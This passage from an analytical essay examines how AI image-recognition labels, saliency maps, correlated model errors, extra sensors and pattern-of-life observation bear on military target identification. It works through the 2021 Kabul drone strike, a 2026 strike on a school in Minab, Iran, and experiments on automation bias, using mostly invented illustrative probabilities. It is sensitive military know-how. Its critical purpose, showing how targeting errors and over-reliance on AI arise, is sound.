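Engineers of automated cars have argued for years about whether different sensors fail independently. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) argues that they approximately do. Metal objects can mislead radar but are unlikely to affect a camera, while bad weather can mislead a camera but is unlikely to affect radar. Cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, both perform worse in fog and snow, but the camera tends to miss objects and the lidar tends to report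 objects that are not there. This difference helps only if missed objects and false detections matter separately, as they do for the truck, where the main concern is a false confirmation.

Sensors can also fail together for reasons unrelated to the scene. In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) sort the faults of cameras, lidar and radar into five groups: hardware, environment, calibration, software, and combinations of these. They find that earlier work gave little attention to the combinations. For example, vibration and heat can shift the alignment between sensors, and their clocks can be out of sync. On a drone carrying a thermal camera and a radar, such a fault could assign a real launcher's radar echo to the pipe carrier beside it.

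Military intelligence staffs divide their sources into disciplines by where the information comes from. In Voss's example, a blurry image prompts a request for electronic intelligence, the discipline that intercepts emissions other than communications, such as radar signals. Analysts would collect emissions from the same coordinates and compare them with data on military radars. Water pipes don't emit radar signals, so a match would rule out the possibility that the image shows water pipes.

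The example works best for weapons that use radar, such as air defence systems. Many truck-mounted rocket launchers have none, so silence says little. Suppose that 20% of launchers give off some recognisable military signal while the drone is listening, and that for 1% of other trucks the drone wrongly attributes one to them. A signal would raise the probability from 67% to 98%, but silence would lower it only to 62%. (These figures are invented too.)

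Intercepted conversations can provide evidence of intentions, which images cannot show, but Voss warns that they reveal at best what a speaker believes. If a driver says on the radio that he is bringing "the tubes", that does not establish what his truck is carrying. Human sources can report who owns the truck, what is under the tarpaulin and where it is going, so they can help establish the truck's legal status as well as its type. They may also be mistaken or lying, so analysts have to assess their credibility. Public sources might mention a pipeline under construction nearby, but the enemy can plant false information in them.

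Voss classes photographs, radar images and other electro-optical pictures together as imagery intelligence. She advises decision-makers to collect more intelligence, particularly from a different discipline, and to work out what else the object could be and then look for information that would support or refute each possibility. For the truck, both pieces of advice favour listening for emissions or asking someone on the ground over taking another picture of the tubes.

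All-source analysis combines the intelligence disciplines in one assessment that states its assumptions and level of certainty. The wording needs care, because under US intelligence standards "likely" can mean a probability as low as 55%. Having several sources also doesn't guarantee that they are independent. Before NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, staff had several databases for verifying the target. A later inquiry, which Voss cites, found that none of them had the embassy's correct location, so checking one against another could not have revealed the mistake.

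### Second opinions without a second sensor

An operator without a second sensor may still have a second model, a later image or a colleague. How much these add can be estimated from how far their errors coincide. If two sources both wrongly report a share $e$ of the trucks that are not launchers, and their errors have a correlation of $r$, the second is wrong in the following share of the cases where the first is wrong:

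$$P(F_2\mid F_1)=e+r(1-e)$$

When $e$ is 5%, a correlation of 0.47 is enough to produce the second case above, in which the sensor confirms half the false alarms.

Running a second model on the same image gives limited confirmation, because neural networks tend to fail on the same images. Gottschalk and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten characters and small photographs, varying the training data, the design and the starting weights. Even the most different networks had errors with a correlation close to 0.60. Training the networks to make different errors could reduce the average correlation to zero, but made the individual networks worse. Giving them different views of the same object, a simplified version of using several sensors, lowered the correlation more efficiently, but not enough to match the benefit of truly independent errors.

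Larger models show the same tendency. Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, compared 17 models that answer questions about pictures. The correlation was 0.67 on average between models of the same family, which share much of their design and training, and 0.53 between models of different families. By one statistical measure, the 17 models were worth fewer than three independent voters. A standard approximation for $n$ equally correlated votes is

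$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

which makes five models of one family worth about 1.4 independent ones. On 2.5% of the questions in one test, the most accurate model was right and the majority was wrong.

Better models may still make the same mistakes as one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate language models had more strongly correlated errors. That study used text, so it is only indirect evidence about image recognition.

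Running the same model on a later image provides even less independent confirmation, at least if little has changed. At 25 frames a second, the model produces 250 labels in ten seconds, but Gottschalk and colleagues note that consecutive frames are strongly correlated. They assume that little correlation remains once a car has driven ten metres. A drone that flies round the truck may likewise reveal a new side, and perhaps whether there is a turntable under the tubes. But if the model needs only the tubes to assign its label, it will probably repeat that label from every angle.

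A human analyst who has not seen the label is a better check. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, compared people with image-recognition networks on everyday objects, using a measure called error consistency. If two observers are right with probabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$, chance alone would make them both right or both wrong in a share $c_{\text{exp}}$ of cases. Error consistency compares this with the observed share, $c_{\text{obs}}$:

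$$c_{\text{exp}}=p_ip_j+(1-p_i)(1-p_j),\qquad \kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means both always fail on the same images. The networks were highly consistent with one another, but their consistency with people was close to 0 on line drawings and on pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture. *LAION-C* (2025), a newer benchmark of unusual images, found values of 0.15 to 0.45 between models and people. Although the image sets differ, these values suggest that a person's errors are far from independent of the model's when both look at the same picture.

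The analyst and the model both depend on what the image contains. If pipes and launch tubes look the same in the thermal image, the analyst can confuse them for the same reason the model can.

An analyst who has already seen the label is even less independent. In an earlier example, an unaided judgement that was four times as common for launchers as for other trucks raised the probability that the vehicle was a launcher from 67% to 89%. Suppose the analyst, when unaided, judges 80% of launchers and 20% of other trucks to be launchers, but accepts the label half the time after seeing it. The analyst would then confirm 90% of the labelled launchers and 60% of the false alarms, and the probability would rise only to 75%. An organisation can avoid this loss without new equipment by asking for the analyst's opinion before showing the label.

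The table applies the measured correlations to the truck example. Every source is assumed to confirm 80% of the launchers and to have an overall error rate of 5%, so the rows differ only in how often errors coincide.

| Source of the confirmation | Error correlation | False alarms confirmed | Probability of a launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor that fails independently | 0 | 5% | 97% |
| Person who has not seen the label, low estimate | 0.15 | 19% | 89% |
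| Person who has not seen the label, high estimate | 0.45 | 48% | 77% |
| Model of a different family | 0.53 | 55% | 74% |
| Separately trained network | 0.60 | 62% | 72% |
| Model of the same family | 0.67 | 69% | 70% |

These are rough illustrations, because the correlations come from characters, everyday photographs and questions about pictures, not thermal images of trucks. If the sources also tended to recognise the same launchers, the values in the later rows would rise by up to two percentage points.

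A saliency map ranks below all of them. It comes from the same image and the same trained model as the label, so it provides no independent check on whether the tubes are pipes. In the earlier example, a map that highlighted the object raised the probability to only 68%. Such a map "confirms" more launchers than the second sensor does, but it also confirms most of the false alarms, which the sensor rarely does.

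### Maps over models that fuse several sensors

Some recognition models take in data from several sensors and return one label, which often improves accuracy. In a 2022 contest to classify objects seen from above, the best entry using both optical and radar images was right 51% of the time, compared with 36% for the best entry using radar alone, according to *Multi-Modal Domain Fusion for Multi-modal Aerial View Object Classification* (2022).

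A label produced from fused sensor data is still only one assessment. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) points out that combining camera, radar and lidar in a single channel provides redundancy but no independence, because the system relies on all three working properly. If a model has already used the radar image, an operator who treats that image as separate confirmation counts some of the evidence twice.

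A saliency map might at least show which sensor the label came from. Vakil, Blasch and colleagues (2021) tried this with US Air Force test data in *Visualizations of Fusion of Electro Optical (EO) and Passive Radio-Frequency (PRF) Data*. The data included video of vehicles and recordings from passive radio receivers, which listen without transmitting. In some scenes, one vehicle drove into a garage and a similar one came out, so video from a single camera could not show which was which.

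The radio data had no map coordinates, so Vakil and colleagues turned them into charts and laid each chart over the video frame from the same moment. They trained a network on the combined pictures and made saliency maps of its decisions. With the radio charts alone, the network did little better than guessing and the maps were blank. It did much better with the combined pictures, though the article gives its F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) as 0.9 in some places and in the low to mid 0.8s in another.

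Vakil and colleagues then sorted the maps by hand, according to whether the highlights fell on the video, the radio chart or both. Highlights on the video were the most common, especially while the target was in view. When the target was out of sight and a similar vehicle was visible, the highlights often covered both the video and the chart. This is consistent with a network that uses the radio data when the video is not enough. But the researchers acknowledge that the sorting is subjective. Highlights are also ambiguous where the chart covers part of the scene, because the network receives both in the same pixels.

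Other methods give each sensor a score. *ReSPEC* (2026) uses derivatives to estimate how much each sensor contributed to a detection. *Investigations on End-to-End Audiovisual Fusion* (2018) calculated the saliency of sound and video separately, and found that the video's saliency almost always rose as the sound got noisier, while the pattern for the sound's saliency was less clear.

Park, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion*, divide the output of a driving model exactly into parts. They first run the model on all the data and record how each layer responds. They then hold those responses fixed, which makes the model linear, and run it with one sensor's input at a time. For a camera image $x_c$ and radar data $x_r$, the fixed model $\hat F$ satisfies

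$$F(x_c,x_r)=\hat F(x_c,0)+\hat F(0,x_r)+\hat F(0,0)$$

In a test of the method, replacing the radar data with data from an unrelated scene changed the radar part of the output almost completely. Its correlation with its earlier value was 0.05, while the camera part's was 1.00. With SHAP, the camera part's correlation was only 0.69.

The method guarantees the perfect figure, because the camera part cannot change with the radar data once the responses are fixed. But the original run, which used both sensors, determined those responses, so the camera part may differ from the model's output with the camera alone. The last term, which belongs to neither sensor, also has some ability to detect vehicles. In models that use attention, a common way of combining inputs, Park and colleagues found terms that cannot be assigned wholly to one sensor.

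Bayer, Münch and Arens (2021), in *A Comparison of Deep Saliency Map Generators on Multispectral Data*, trained a detector on both visible and infrared images. The RISE saliency maps for this detector were smaller and followed the object's shape more closely than those for detectors trained on one band. Each map explained a single image, so the difference came from the training, and a tidier map is not evidence that two sensors agreed about the object.

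### Whether a map can show that one sensor decided

Suppose a fused model scores the truck 0.92 with both thermal and radar images and 0.30 with neither. The table shows how the SHAP rule divides the 0.62 difference between the sensors for three possible models, again with invented scores.

| Model | Thermal only | Radar only | Thermal's share | Radar's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.585 | 0.035 |
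| B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The shares show that model A's label depends almost entirely on the thermal image. An operator who had treated the two sensors as corroborating each other would have good reason to stop doing so. A map that separates the sensors can therefore be a useful warning, if its method is faithful to the model.

Equal shares are harder to interpret. Models B and C have the same shares, but in model B either sensor alone would have led to the label, while in model C the label required both and depends on a combination that no second source has checked. The scores in the middle columns show this difference, and a technician can obtain them by running the model with one sensor withheld at a time. As with covering part of an image, the result depends on what replaces the missing data.

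Even model B does not establish that the sensors fail independently. The radar and thermal images might both lead to the label because both show a row of cylinders. Testing this requires counting the errors the two sensors share on trucks whose identity is known.

### When there is no second sensor

A practical objection is that a second sensor is often unavailable or arrives too late, whereas Bayer and colleagues could produce a Grad-CAM map in a tenth of a second. Voss acknowledges that satellite imagery of a new target can be difficult to get immediately, and that armed forces always want more intelligence than they can collect. In a large war, many requests would go unanswered, and only the most important targets would get several sensors. Commanders also rarely make civilian objects a collection priority, so information that would identify a pipe carrier may be especially scarce.

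These constraints limit what a commander can feasibly do before deciding, but they don't change how often false alarms have highlights on the tubes. With only the label and an on-object map, the probability in the example is 68%, whether the nearest radar is overhead or a day away. A commander whose troops are under fire may have to decide at 68%, but should not treat the map as a substitute for the missing sensor and decide as though the probability were 97%.

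## Observation over time and evidence of use

A second sensor can help establish whether the tubes on the truck are pipes, but it is less useful for finding out what the truck is used for and who is near it. Those facts may determine whether the truck is a lawful target, and analysts usually have to watch it for a while to learn them. They call the result a pattern of life, a record of what people, vehicles or sites regularly do.

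### How analysts build the record

Suppose a drone observes the truck many times over a month. Each time, analysts note where the truck is, who gets in and out, and what is on the bed. From these notes they establish a baseline, which is the truck's ordinary activity. On most working days it leaves a yard at seven with a full load, drives to an open trench and comes back empty in the afternoon.

Analysts also look for links between places and people. For example, the men who ride in the truck work at the trench, and two other trucks from the yard make the same trip. Links let analysts use what they know about one place to understand another, but mistakes spread the same way. If analysts wrongly believe that the yard belongs to a rocket unit, they will suspect every vehicle that stops there.

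A record like this can change the probability far more than a highlight can. In the earlier example, the label "rocket launcher" gave the truck a 67% probability of being one. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 90% of pipe carriers but only 2% of launchers would show a month of such deliveries. The odds then fall from 2 to 1 in favour of a launcher to about 22 to 1 against, a probability of about 4%. A launcher's crew could imitate a delivery round, but they would have to keep it up for a month and find a way to return with an empty bed.

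Finally, analysts look for departures from the baseline. Suppose the truck drives one night to a wood from which the enemy fired rockets a week earlier. It is still a pipe carrier, but someone may be using it to move rockets. The strength of this evidence depends on how often other trucks make similar trips. If 30% of trucks that carry rockets make an unexplained night trip in a given month, and 10% of trucks that don't carry them do too, the likelihood ratio is only 3. Analysts therefore need the truck's own baseline to notice that the trip is unusual, and a baseline for other trucks to judge how suspicious it is.

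A single image provides neither baseline. Voss describes a photograph as a snapshot that analysts may have to verify again because things change. A video camera follows one thing and can miss something important outside its field of view.

### The Kabul strike

On 29 August 2021, during the American evacuation of Kabul, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla and killed ten civilians, three men and seven children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for Nutrition and Education International, an American aid group. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), a one-page summary of the official inquiry, reports that an attack at the airport three days before the strike had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghan civilians.

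General Kenneth McKenzie, the commander responsible, described the day's events in a briefing published by U.S. Central Command (2021). In the 36 hours before the strike, American leaders at the airport and in the strike cell, the team that ran the operation, received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats, some of them conflicting. The intelligence repeatedly indicated that ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, would use a white Corolla, one of the most common cars in Kabul. The strongest lead was a compound that ISIS-K planners were believed to use, and as many as six drones watched it that morning. A white Corolla arrived there at 8:52, and the drones followed it for about eight hours.

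The strike cell interpreted several ordinary events as signs of an attack:

| What the cameras showed | How the strike cell read it | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| Men receiving a bag at the compound | A possible link to the airport attack, in which the bomber used a computer bag | A computer bag |
| Men loading the car's boot | Explosives | Apparently water jugs |
| A man approaching the parked car | A co-conspirator | A civilian |
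| A large fireball after the missile hit | Explosives in the car | Most likely a propane tank |

The explanation of the bag comes from Air & Space Forces Magazine, the explanation of the jugs from Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*, and the rest from McKenzie's briefing.

Coincidence also played a part. At about 11:20, while the men were unloading bags and jugs from the car at a compound that included the aid group's office, intelligence arrived that an ISIS-K cell leader was dropping off supplies in Kabul. McKenzie said the military learned only afterwards that the office was there. Late in the afternoon, the car backed into a compound about three kilometres from the airport, the closest it had come all day, and the strike followed two minutes later.

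McKenzie said the strike cell had reached "reasonable certainty" that the car was an imminent threat, the same standard that American troops in Iraq had on their cards. He gave no percentage. He also said the strike team was convinced there were no civilians in the area.

McKenzie told reporters that this was "not a rushed strike", but also that there had been no time to develop a pattern of life. Both statements can be true, because eight hours of video provided many observations of the car but no record of what its driver did on other days. The strike cell also could not easily compare him with other drivers. McKenzie said the military had tracked many other people, but nobody else as closely. If drones had followed several aid workers for a day, analysts might have seen that bags, jugs and repeated stops were normal.

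The strike cell had even less time to find out who was in the last compound. McKenzie's timeline leaves two minutes between the car's arrival and the strike. But a CNN report carried by East Idaho News, *US military admits it killed 10 civilians and targeted wrong vehicle*, says that operators watched the courtyard for up to four or five minutes. The footage showed a child there two minutes before the missile launch. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, said that to see it "you have to be like no kidding looking for it", as quoted in Just Security's *The Missing Kabul Drone Strike Report* (2021). Six of nine witnesses in the first military investigation said they learned immediately afterwards that the strike might have killed civilians, according to the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*. Within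 three hours, analysts believed that three children were dead.

### Why many observations can amount to one

Said interviewed 29 people for his inquiry, 22 of them directly involved. He found no violation of the law of war and attributed the deaths to execution errors, communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for existing beliefs. His full report is classified, and Just Security objects that the public therefore cannot check his legal conclusions.

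In his briefing, Said identified the main failure as linking the intelligence to "that house and that car". McKenzie had defended the link to the house. He considered that first compound definitely linked to ISIS-K, partly because rockets were fired from there at the airport the next day. On either account, the link to the car was wrong, and the strike cell interpreted everything the car did afterwards in light of that link.

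To combine several observations $O_1,\dots,O_n$ about a hypothesis $H$, an analyst has to ask how probable each one is given those that came before:

$$\frac{P(O_1,\dots,O_n\mid H)}{P(O_1,\dots,O_n\mid \text{not }H)}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(O_i\mid H,O_1,\dots,O_{i-1})}{P(O_i\mid \text{not }H,O_1,\dots,O_{i-1})}$$

Suppose a suspected car has a 5% probability of carrying a bomb. A neutral observer would judge a given stop suspicious for 60% of bombers and 30% of innocent drivers, so each suspicious stop has a likelihood ratio of 2. If six independent stops in a row look suspicious, their combined likelihood ratio is 64, and the probability that the car is carrying a bomb rises to 77%.

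Now suppose that the observer already believes the car is carrying a bomb, and would interpret a stop as suspicious for 95% of bombers and 90% of innocent drivers. Each suspicious stop has a ratio of about 1.06, and all six together have a ratio of 1.4. The correct probability is 7%, but an observer unaware of the bias would still give each stop a ratio of 2 and arrive at 77%, and watching for longer would widen the gap.

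A neutral observer can also overcount the evidence. An innocent aid worker on a delivery round is likely to make several stops and carry several loads, so once one stop looks suspicious, the next probably will too. His job alone might explain six such observations. In the formula, the later ratios then fall towards 1.

One way to limit the bias is to have someone who doesn't know the hypothesis describe the footage. The inspector general recommended procedures to reduce confirmation bias, but the published summary does not list them. According to Just Security, Said reported that nobody involved in the strike had raised a concern.

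### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), based on Bloomberg's reporting, reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) gives at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials. *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* (Stewart and Ali) reported at the time that Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said 150 students had died, which Reuters could not independently confirm. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) reported figures from the Iranian authorities as high as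 180 and quoted a journalist who disputed them.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Commercial satellite images show walls and entrances separating it from the base. According to the Los Angeles Times, the separation appears to have been complete by 2017, while Amnesty International, cited by Livingstone, dates the wall to between 2013 and 2016. An image from 2018 shows a football pitch, rows for assembly and play markings on the ground. The school resembled the converted barracks in the earlier example, except that its conversion left traces visible from above.

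Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg that the target data still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. One analyst had noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The officials also blamed the pressure to prepare more than 1,000 targets for the first 24 hours and deep cuts to the staff who assess risks to civilians. None of those staff reviewed the site, though it is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts.

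Accounts of AI's role differ. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed human analysts for missing the changes. The officials in Bloomberg's September report said that some Central Command personnel had relied too heavily on Maven, Palantir's targeting platform, and had expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir said that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. A person familiar with the matter said that Palantir has added a feature since the strike that rechecks the intelligence behind a target.

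These accounts are compatible. The analysts left an old classification in place, and some of those who used it assumed that the software would catch such errors. Neither account reports that a recognition model labelled an image of the school as a military building.

By 21 September 2026, the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility, and the Pentagon had not released its investigation, which officials described as nearly complete for several months. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report of delays. The findings about outdated data therefore come mainly from anonymous officials, although anyone can check the satellite images.

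In conclusions published that September, a UN fact-finding mission found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". It also found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The report is not binding, and no court has tested its findings.

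### What a map of the school could have shown

Suppose a recognition model had nevertheless labelled a satellite image of the site "military compound". A saliency map would probably have highlighted the outer wall, the long building or the base next door, none of which shows what happened inside the school's walls.

If the image was taken before the conversion, the map could not have marked the new entrances or the pitch. With a recent image, a Grad-CAM map would still have left out the play markings if they lowered the score for "military compound", because the method sets negative totals to zero. A method that covers one region at a time could have given the markings a negative value if the model had learned to associate them with schools. That value might have drawn a reviewer's attention to the markings, though they were visible without a map.

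The building's use as a school consisted largely of activities such as children arriving in the morning, lining up and going home. Images from several school days might have shown this routine, but an image taken during a holiday would have shown an empty yard. Even without images of the routine, two satellite images taken years apart would have shown that the building had been separated from the base. Albergotti writes that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new images, and that it is unclear whether anyone requested a computer comparison.

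Public sources could also have shown that the building was a school. Stewart and Ali found archived copies of the school's website, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. The journalist quoted by Fox News said that the school was for children of members of the Revolutionary Guard's navy. Even if that is true, it would not make the building a military objective, because the parents' jobs do not change how it is used.

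### Four points of comparison

| | Saliency map | Pattern of life |
|---|---|---|
| Question answered | Which parts of the image affected the model's score | What the object is used for and who is there |
| Independence from the label | None, since both come from the same image and model | Events can be independent, but observers who know the label may be biased |
| How it goes wrong | It misrepresents the model, or correctly shows a mistaken model's reasons | Records go out of date, coverage has gaps, or observers misread ordinary acts |
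| Whether the error can be seen at the time | Sometimes, when the highlight is off the object | Sometimes, when observers look for signs against the hypothesis |

The second point favours pattern-of-life evidence less than it first seems to. A truck carrying pipes will drive to its trench however a model has labelled it, but an operator may start watching the truck only because of that label. The Kabul case shows how much an initial suspicion can shape what observers see, although the suspicion there came from intelligence reports rather than a recognition model.

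The last point favours pattern-of-life evidence more clearly. In Kabul, the child was visible in the footage before the strike, and at Minab the pitch had been visible for years, so another observer could have noticed either in time. A saliency map that correctly highlights the tubes on a pipe carrier contains nothing that would show another observer the vehicle had been misidentified.

### Attacks on people whose identity was unknown

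The United States has also used pattern-of-life evidence to attack people it could not name. In "signature strikes" in Pakistan and Yemen, it killed people because their behaviour resembled that of militants. Similarly, McKenzie said the military chose the car in the Kabul strike because of its movement at a suspected site. The Intercept (2021) concluded from that strike that the evidence behind fatal attacks is often "razor thin". Hina Shamsi of the American Civil Liberties Union, quoted by the Washington Examiner, asked how many other people the military had unjustly killed over the years.

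The objection is serious, because even a fairly distinctive pattern of behaviour can mostly pick out civilians. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 groups of men in a region are fighters, and 80% of those 50 travel at night in convoys, compared with 5% of the other groups. The pattern would then fit 40 groups of fighters and about 500 other groups, so only about 7% of the groups it picked out would be fighters. Hours of video of such a group can look thorough but add little evidence if they show only more of the same behaviour.

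Observation is more reliable when it tests an identification that other evidence supports. Before the 2022 strike in Kabul that killed Ayman al-Zawahiri, the leader of al-Qaeda, the president received updates on the target throughout May and June, according to The White House's *Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official* (2022). He met advisers to scrutinise the intelligence as confidence in the identification grew. This is one success, described by the government that carried it out, so it does not show how often such identifications are wrong. But the analysts were trying to identify a particular person and could look for signs that the man in Kabul was someone else. In a signature strike, where the behaviour is the reason for the attack, analysts have no named person to compare the target with.

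## How a convincing highlight raises an operator's confidence

In Kabul, an early suspicion led observers to read ordinary stops and loads as signs of an attack. A label on a screen can similarly shape how an operator reads a single image. A highlight may strengthen this effect because it marks the feature that led to the label, and the operator may then count the label and the highlight as two observations when they are based on the same one.

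This would be a case of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. It can lead to errors of commission, where a person acts on wrong advice, such as by confirming the label "rocket launcher" on a pipe carrier. It can also lead to errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. According to officials, something like this happened before the Minab strike, when staff expected Maven to flag outdated information. A highlight mainly encourages errors of commission, but a highlight on the tubes could also draw the operator's eye away from an unmarked water pump at the edge of the image.

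### How one row of tubes becomes a confirmed launcher

The label first suggests a hypothesis. An operator who might have asked "What kind of truck is this?" now asks "Is this a rocket launcher?" The highlight then directs the eye to the tubes, which fit the hypothesis, but not to the places where the truck lacks a launcher's turntable and jacks.

Next, the operator recognises the tubes and takes this as a separate check on the model. The tubes really are on the truck, but the model had already used them, so seeing them again doesn't test its conclusion. The highlight may also make the model seem more reliable. *AttributionLab* (2023) calls it confirmation bias to judge a map correct because it marks the expected object, since the network may have used something else.

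Finally, the operator reports that the identification is confirmed. In the 2020 exercise with the decommissioned tank, soldiers confirmed the program's choice and a message went to a rocket launcher. A commander can't tell from the word "confirmed" whether the operator found new evidence or looked again at the old, and may therefore believe that two sources agree.

A simplified calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that tubes are visible on 90% of launchers and 5% of other trucks, that the model applies its label whenever it detects them, that the map always marks them and that the operator always recognises them. The label $L$, the highlight $H$ and the recognition $R$ then always occur together, so

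$$\frac{P(L,H,R\mid\text{launcher})}{P(L,H,R\mid\text{other})}=\frac{P(\text{tubes}\mid\text{launcher})}{P(\text{tubes}\mid\text{other})}=\frac{0.90}{0.05}=18$$

The label alone has the same likelihood ratio, so the probability of a launcher stays at 67%.

Suppose the operator gives the recognition a ratio of 4, as though it were an independent judgement. A commander then sees the label on another display, mistakes the operator's report for a separate opinion, and multiplies by the label's ratio of 18 a second time.

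| Stage | What the person believes | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| The label appears | 67% | 67% |
| The operator recognises the highlighted tubes | 89% | 67% |
| The commander combines the operator's report with the label | 99% | 67% |

The operator can make this mistake without anyone in the chain being careless or dishonest. It resembles the mistake of the operator who reached 91% by overrating the highlight itself, but here the tubes enter the calculation three times. The available experiments test parts of this account, mainly whether people accept wrong labels when a map accompanies them. They do not directly measure whether people count the same evidence more than once.

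### Whether heat maps help people spot wrong labels

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies of visual explanations, each with 50 online participants. In one task, participants saw a picture and an explanation of the model's prediction, and judged whether the prediction was correct. They were not told the name of the predicted class. With Grad-CAM maps of birds, they believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. With everyday objects, they believed 70.8% of the correct predictions and 55.2% of the wrong ones.

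A participant's verdict of "correct" thus had a likelihood ratio of 0.724/0.672, or 1.08, for birds and 1.28 for everyday objects. In the truck example, the ratio for birds would raise the probability of a launcher from 67% to 68%, and the ratio for everyday objects would raise it to 72%. The ratio for birds is close to the 1.06 invented for an on-object map in the earlier example, though it is based on people's verdicts rather than the position of the highlight.

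Kim and colleagues call this result confirmation bias, but they had no comparison group without maps, because participants who saw neither a label nor a map would have had nothing to judge. Participants could hardly distinguish right from wrong predictions with the maps, but the study does not show that the maps caused them to believe the wrong ones. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also criticises HIVE for asking people to rate vague qualities on fine scales, although its objections mainly concern explanations that compare parts of an image with stored examples.

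Participants' confidence had almost no correlation with how well the highlight fell on the object, which doesn't fit the simplest version of the mechanism. Perhaps any map was enough to reassure them, or perhaps, without a label, they had no firm expectation for the highlight to match.

In another task, participants saw four maps, each for a different unnamed class, and had to choose the correct one. With birds, they succeeded 71.2% of the time when the model was right but only 26.4% when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Showing an operator the map for "cargo truck" beside the one for "rocket launcher" could reveal that the two maps look alike, but these results suggest it probably would not help the operator tell which label is true.

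Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, included a comparison group without maps. They asked 320 non-experts to decide whether a model's label was right. Everyone saw the picture, the label and the model's score. Some also saw a heat map, and others saw three training pictures of the predicted class. At least 30 people used each type of display, and each person answered 30 scored questions about either everyday objects or dog breeds.

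| Shown besides the label and score | Correct decisions, everyday objects | Correct decisions, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map made without the model | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three training pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Extremal Perturbation searches for the small part of a picture that keeps the model's score for the label highest. On dog breeds, people were significantly less accurate when shown either its maps or the training pictures than when shown no explanation. The small drop in accuracy with Grad-CAM was not statistically significant. On everyday objects, accuracy did not differ significantly among the three kinds of heat map.

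The maps in the fourth row came from a program that marks the most eye-catching object in a picture and has no connection with the model that assigned the label. They cannot show what the model relied on, yet people did about as well with them as with Grad-CAM. The random highlights in the hotel-review experiment had a similar effect. So when people do better with a heat map, that doesn't establish that they learned anything about the model.

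### Why more acceptance can pass for better judgement

Nguyen and colleagues deliberately included many mislabeled pictures: a third of the set had correct labels, a third had ordinary errors, and a third were adversarial images, altered slightly to fool the model. When they left out the adversarial images and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in practice, heat maps seemed more useful. On everyday objects, accuracy rose from 84.8% with the label and score to as much as 88.8% with a map.

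These findings can be consistent if maps make people accept more labels, correct or not. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Bansal and colleagues (2021) attributed the gains from explanations in experiments with text to people becoming more likely to accept the machine's answer, whether or not it was correct. Nguyen and colleagues also found that people accepted more answers when shown explanations, except when the explanations were maps made without the model. On adversarial pictures of dogs, explanations tended to make people agree with wrong labels.

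The effect on accuracy then depends on how many labels are right. Of the 270 trucks labelled "rocket launcher", 180 are launchers. Suppose, with invented figures, that operators without maps accept 80% of the correct labels and 40% of the wrong ones, and that maps raise both rates by ten percentage points. Operators would then make 207 correct decisions instead of 198, raising accuracy from 73% to 77%, but they would also accept 45 trucks that were not launchers, instead of 36.

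This would look like an improvement in an evaluation that reported only accuracy. If only a third of the labels were right, the same change in behaviour would lower accuracy from 67% to 63%. The operators would be no better at distinguishing launchers from pipe carriers in either case. Anyone testing saliency maps for targeting therefore needs to report separately how often operators accept wrong labels.

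These experiments are several years old, and the model that Nguyen and colleagues used was right on only about 73% of everyday pictures. Newer models make fewer mistakes, which may make the remaining ones harder to catch. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied (cited in Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*). An operator who has seen a hundred correct labels with neat highlights on the vehicles may look less carefully at the next one.

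### When an explanation makes checking cheap

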